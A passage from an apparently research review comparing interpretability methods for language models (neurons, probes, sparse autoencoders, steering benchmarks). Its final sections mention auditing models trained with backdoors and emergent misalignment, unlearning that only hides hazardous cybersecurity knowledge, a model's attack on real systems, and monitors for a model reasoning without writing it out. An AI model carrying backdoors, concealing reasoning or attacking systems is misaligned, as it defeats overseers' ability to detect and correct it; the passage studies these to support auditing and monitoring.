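On the grid, the lens is unsupervised, although each direction comes with a name. It is harder to place on the model axis, because J is an average and nothing is fitted to activations, which suggests a model-free method, but reading an activation through J assumes that a single linear map can replace all the later layers. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

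### Single neurons

The simplest list of candidate concepts is the network's own neurons, meaning the units in a perceptron's hidden layer, taken after the non-linear function. There is more reason to expect these units to be meaningful than the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match need not change what the network computes, so its coordinates are largely arbitrary. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special.

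The usual argument against treating individual neurons as concepts is based on superposition, since a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't give each concept its own neuron. Early work found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but much of the field turned to sparse dictionaries because of reports of polysemantic neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that perceptron neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder latents, and used the neurons to trace which units cause a given behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), writing for the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They reported three results from the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

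Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in each pass through the network raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either only one mode or one that had far more effect than the others.

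AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, a separate model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The model's simulated activations also undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, though this figure covers only the range where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

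These results are compatible with superposition. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from one concept and 0.1 from each of twenty others. An activation of 0.3 could come from any three of the twenty, but an activation above 1 almost always means that the main concept is present. Ignoring weak activations would then make the neuron appear to represent a single concept, even though it responds to 21. The findings suggest that the network mostly doesn't need the ambiguous activations, but they don't show that every concept has its own neuron.

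The disagreement is also partly about what counts as one concept. Tigges and colleagues judge a neuron by its role in the network's computations, and point out that seemingly unrelated responses may share a role. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their detection test is also fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron, so an overly broad description could pass it, as "the word stop" did for Gao and colleagues' latent.

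Using neurons as the units requires neither labels nor a fitted model, so the approach is closest to the unsupervised, model-free cell. The architecture supplies the units, whereas clustering finds them by computing a summary of the activations. People or AI agents then have to name the neurons, which is becoming much easier to do on a large scale. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November.

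Describing every neuron is still a different task from finding a given concept. Tense could be spread over hundreds of neurons, each with an accurate description such as "verbs in news reports" or "dates in biographies". To read or change the tense, an analyst would then have to learn how to combine these neurons, most obviously by training a probe.

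## Experiments that compare the classes

An analyst who wants to read or change one concept, such as tense, could train a probe, subtract one average activation from another, or look for a latent or a neuron that already responds to the concept. Several groups have compared these methods on the same networks and data, as CausalGym did for English grammar. How the methods rank depends heavily on whether the task is to detect a concept in a text or steer a model towards it.

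### Detecting known concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatically written descriptions of the latents of published sparse autoencoders. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. The test used about 72 more examples per concept, some of which contained a related word in a different sense, such as "bridge" in a text about dental bridges.

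These are the mean AUROCs for detection:

| Method | Concept labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together | Yes | 0.938 |
| Rating by another language model | No | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| First principal component of differences between random pairs | No | 0.712 |
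| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 |
| First principal component | No | 0.652 |

The top three methods did not differ significantly, so with labels available, training a predictor had no clear advantage over subtracting two averages.

The autoencoders scored low mostly because the automatic descriptions of their latents often didn't lead to a good detector, even though the dictionaries usually contained one. Each concept came from the description of one latent, and those latents scored 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the latent that separated them best, the score rose to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference of means.

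Word counts alone reached 0.914, so most of these concepts can be detected from the words a text uses. The methods differed more when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of texts contained it. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts, and from 0.77 to 0.28 for latents chosen by description.

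### From token scores to a verdict

These detectors score individual tokens, while the labels apply to whole texts, so the researcher has to decide how to combine the scores. This step, called pooling, can matter more than the choice of method. Goldberg and colleagues trained linear separators for labelled concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and compared several ways of deciding whether an input contains a concept. The table gives F1 scores for three image datasets and three text datasets. "Summary vector" means one activation that represents the whole input, and "prompting" means asking the model directly.

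| Data | Last token | Average over tokens | Summary vector | Prompting | Strongest tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
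| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Using only the tokens with the strongest activations worked best on all six. Accuracy fell when the detector also counted activations below the top 5% to 10% of those found on tokens with the concept.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this by the way attention spreads a concept between tokens. Let sᵢ be token i's score for the concept. An attention head that both reads and writes the concept's direction changes the score to

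sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

where λ and γ are positive constants and each token's weights α add up to 1. Tokens with high scores therefore attend most to other tokens with high scores. Suppose that λ = γ = 1 and that 100 tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 98 zeros. After one step, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, but the gap between the second and the rest has grown only to 1.13. Over many layers, a few tokens pull away from the others. With enough layers, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among high scores would shrink again, but real networks seem to stop before that.

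The best way to pool token scores also depends on input length. Kramár and colleagues found that relying on the highest-scoring tokens caused many false alarms on very long prompts.

Pooling may also explain some of the disagreement about sparse-autoencoder probes, which are classifiers trained on a dictionary's codes instead of the activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two 2025 studies that reached different conclusions. Gallifant and colleagues reported that these probes did well on Gemma models compared with classifiers that saw only the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline, an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the apparent advantage of the autoencoder probes shrank.

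A weak baseline, such as one that uses only the last token's activation, could mislead. If a text mentions France once, near the beginning, codes pooled over all its tokens will include the France latent, while the last token's activation may contain little trace of France. Comparing the two then partly measures which classifier received information from the relevant token. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't think pooling explains all of the disagreement, because both studies examined it. Settling the disagreement would require using the same model, data, classifier and method of choosing latents.

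### When concepts are correlated

AxBench tests one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues instead labelled every sentence for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, which let them control how strongly the values of two concepts were correlated. For example, they could add copies of positive sentences about science until positive sentiment and science reached a chosen correlation. They then trained probes and several types of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 other sentences.

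For each value of a concept, the researchers found the latent whose activity correlated best with it, then averaged these correlations. They scored the probes' outputs in the same way. Probes scored higher than the latents, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. The probes' scores were steady until that correlation reached about 0.5, then declined.

Autoencoders trained on shifts between sentences were the best or nearly the best unsupervised method, and their scores stayed level even when the two values always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues say the theory behind the method predicts this. The result is still surprising, because they also note that no method can separate two fully correlated concepts without further assumptions.

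The ordinary autoencoders did worse mainly because they spread each concept over many latents. Most latents predicted only one concept, but a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. A simple classifier with access to all the latents could recover every concept almost perfectly. The main score allows only one latent per value, so it penalises a dictionary for splitting a concept even if no information is missing. This penalty is reasonable when an analyst wants to watch or steer a single latent, but less so when a probe will combine several latents.

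Training the autoencoders on specially curated data made little difference. Published autoencoders, trained on large amounts of natural text, scored about as well as the best of those trained on the experiment's own sentences, except for the shift autoencoder on Pythia.

### ReFT-r1 and the steering results

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions and tried to make the answers include an unrelated concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0, while ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. They chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

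They also introduced their own method, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one direction w for both detection and steering. It first computes a reading for each token:

aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ)

During training, it then moves every token's activation along w by the average of the k largest readings in the text:

hᵢ + (average of the k largest readings) · w

It keeps the network frozen and adjusts w to minimise

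−log p(response with the concept) + λ · (sum of all the other readings)

The first term rewards a direction w that makes the network more likely to produce a response containing the concept. The size of the push depends on the readings, so w has to detect the concept as well as produce it. The second term keeps the readings low on most tokens. ReFT-r1 uses labels and fits a model, so it belongs with trained probes, but, like distributed alignment search, it learns from the network's output.

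| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labels | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered slightly worse than a principal component found without labels. This fits Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns, because a probe's weights are a filter and steering needs a pattern. Similarly, using labels to choose latents greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that there is little overlap between the latents that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

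The difference of means has a higher average than the autoencoders, but it won only about 60% of the direct comparisons. ReFT-r1's lead is much larger, probably partly because it trains on something close to the test, which is to make the model write text that contains the concept. How far it trailed prompting depended on the model. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.633 to prompting's 0.698. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the gap was wider, at 0.401 to 1.072, mostly because the larger model responded much better to prompts.

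The gap between activations and autoencoder codes was wider in a test of language control. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. The difference of means scored 84.5 when computed from the activations and 42.3 when computed from an autoencoder's codes. However, the two versions used different layers, 20 and 25, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

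### Separate latents, mixed effects

Mueller and colleagues used their four labelled concepts to test whether adding one concept also changes others, which AxBench's steering score doesn't measure. They set the latent most correlated with a concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data, then used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the summed changes in the values of all the other concepts.

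Steering raised the target value as intended, but mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the three types of autoencoder reported. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. There are seven to nine other values, so each changes by about half as much as the target on average. Some individual latents had much higher selectivity, above 1.

To test whether the latents interfere with one another, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum and the joint effect agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00.

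Effects can add up exactly without being selective, as the running example shows. Adding the vector (1, −1) to an activation raises the tense value c by 2 and lowers formality d by 1. Adding (1, 1) raises formality by 1. Adding both raises tense by 2 and leaves formality unchanged, which is exactly the sum of the separate effects. But the first vector still isn't selective for tense, because it also lowers formality. Side effects on the output therefore need to be measured even when there is evidence that two latents operate separately.

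These selectivity figures cover only autoencoders, so they don't show that a difference of means or a probe would steer more selectively. The steering was also very strong, at five times the highest activation, and weaker steering might have fewer side effects.

### Concepts with several values

A single direction can represent whether a text mentions animals, but it can't easily represent the variety of animals. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten methods on six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It used four models, from Gemma-3-1B to Gemma-3-27B, and gave each method activations from just before a word such as "lion" or "Egypt".

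Each method returns a region of activation space, such as a line, a flat subspace or a curve. The researchers draw a point s from the region and mix it into the current activation h:

(1 − α)h + αs

If the region represents animals, the resulting texts should mention animals, and different points should produce different ones. The score is therefore the harmonic mean of AxBench's three ratings and a fourth for diversity, which is high if the texts cover many animals and many kinds of animal. These are the averages over all six concepts for Gemma-3-1B:

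| Method | Region | Score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Five methods, including probes, differences of means and principal components | Subspace centred on the concept's average activation | 1.54 to 1.59 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | One local region | 1.40 |
| Random points around the average | No preferred directions | 1.39 |
| Difference of means | One direction | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Several latents' directions | 0.99 |
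| Prompting | None | 0.98 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction | 0.68 |

Class made little difference among the five best methods. Principal components, which don't use labels for individual animals, did about as well as probes and differences of means, which do. All five methods start from the same average activation, and that average explains most of their success on this model, since random points around it did better than any single direction. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre of each subspace to zero, scores fell on every model. But random points did much worse on the three larger models, so the directions matter there as well as the average.

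The comparison disadvantages single directions and autoencoder latents. Their regions pass through zero, so mixing in a point with α = 0.5 halves everything in the activation that lies outside the region. The other methods replace what is removed with a typical activation for the concept. Researchers normally add a single direction to an activation without shrinking the activation. Appapogu and colleagues tried this, but the model then kept mentioning the same few animals. ReFT-r1's last place here is therefore compatible with its lead over the other steering vectors in AxBench.

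Fitting a curve worked well for days of the week, the only concept Appapogu and colleagues tested it on. On Gemma-3-27B, a spline through all seven days scored 1.93, compared with 1.87 for prompting and at most 1.84 for the subspaces. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.71, below both prompting (1.86) and the subspaces (1.75 to 1.81). Across all concepts, prompting was the best method on the three larger models.

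The benchmark also measures whether a method generalises beyond its training examples. The researchers held out some animals, or whole categories such as mammals, and counted the animals that appeared in the steered texts but not in the training examples. Factor analysis, which resembles principal components but models noise separately, produced 72, a single difference of means 41 and ReFT-r1 6. For countries, the mixture of factor analysers produced the most, with 65. However, it had learned its regions from general text, which probably included the held-out countries.

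### Whether the tests are fair

Benchmarks that start from a list of concepts favour methods that use labels. AxBench's supervised methods learned from examples much like those in the test, so they could also exploit accidental regularities such as authorship. GPT-4o mini wrote the training responses with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a probe could reduce its errors by recognising GPT-4o mini's style. A probe that relied only on style would fail on the misleading test examples, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, but style would still help with the rest. An autoencoder trained on general text does not have this advantage unless somebody uses the examples to choose its latents.

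Other choices put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the base model, while the benchmark used the instruction-tuned version. Wu and colleagues add that the automatic descriptions tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so the poor results partly reflect bad descriptions. On the other hand, the concept list favored the autoencoders because it came from their own latents. A list that people wrote independently might include concepts for which an autoencoder has no latent.

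Some experiments also mix up the effect of a latent with the damage from reconstruction. If a researcher replaces an activation with an edited reconstruction, the network loses everything the dictionary failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

h + (z′ − z)D

where z and z′ are the codes before and after the edit. Mueller and colleagues did this, so reconstruction errors don't explain the side effects they found.

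Studies can also disagree because their tasks call for handling the same information differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a text's language. Removing it from the text's representation helps a search engine match documents across languages, while strengthening it raises scores on CLaS-Bench. A dictionary with a latent that isolates language well could be useful for both tasks, but neither score would show whether the network itself uses that latent.

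There is a strong practical case for using labels when the concepts are known. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost under a cent. Mueller and colleagues also recommend supervised methods to anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for. An autoencoder costs far more to train, and its main attraction is that it might reveal a concept nobody thought to label. None of these benchmarks measures that ability, because they score methods only on concepts chosen in advance.

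### Finding concepts that nobody listed

The number of latents that people can interpret would be a poor measure of what a method has discovered. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments by Heap and colleagues in which, in several settings, autoencoders got similar overall interpretability scores whether they were trained on networks with random weights or on trained networks. A clear description of a latent may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned.

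Auditing a deliberately misaligned model is a better test because researchers already know the flaw that the auditor has to find. In the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, natural language autoencoders performed better than the other tools, but agents that couldn't see the training data still failed far more often than they succeeded.

There is similar evidence for single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after further training that introduced hidden problems. These included backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off the bad behaviour, and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity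 knowledge, and found that most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

They also tested neurons on known concepts. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The detection result agrees with AxBench. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, so labels gave less of an advantage than in detection.

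Auditing tests are limited because a behaviour that researchers trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The tests also mostly compare unlabelled tools with one another, since an auditor can't train a probe for a behaviour before suspecting it. Evidence from ordinary research is less systematic but avoids the first problem. In both Gurnee and colleagues' line-break study and the search for the mistranslated training examples, researchers got their first clues from unlabelled tools and used other methods to check their findings.

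Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into work of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved away from trying to break networks down completely into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One use is investigating a model's misbehavior, such as an attack on real computer systems, to find out what the model was representing at the time and which parts of the context drove its decision.

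The other main use is monitoring. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
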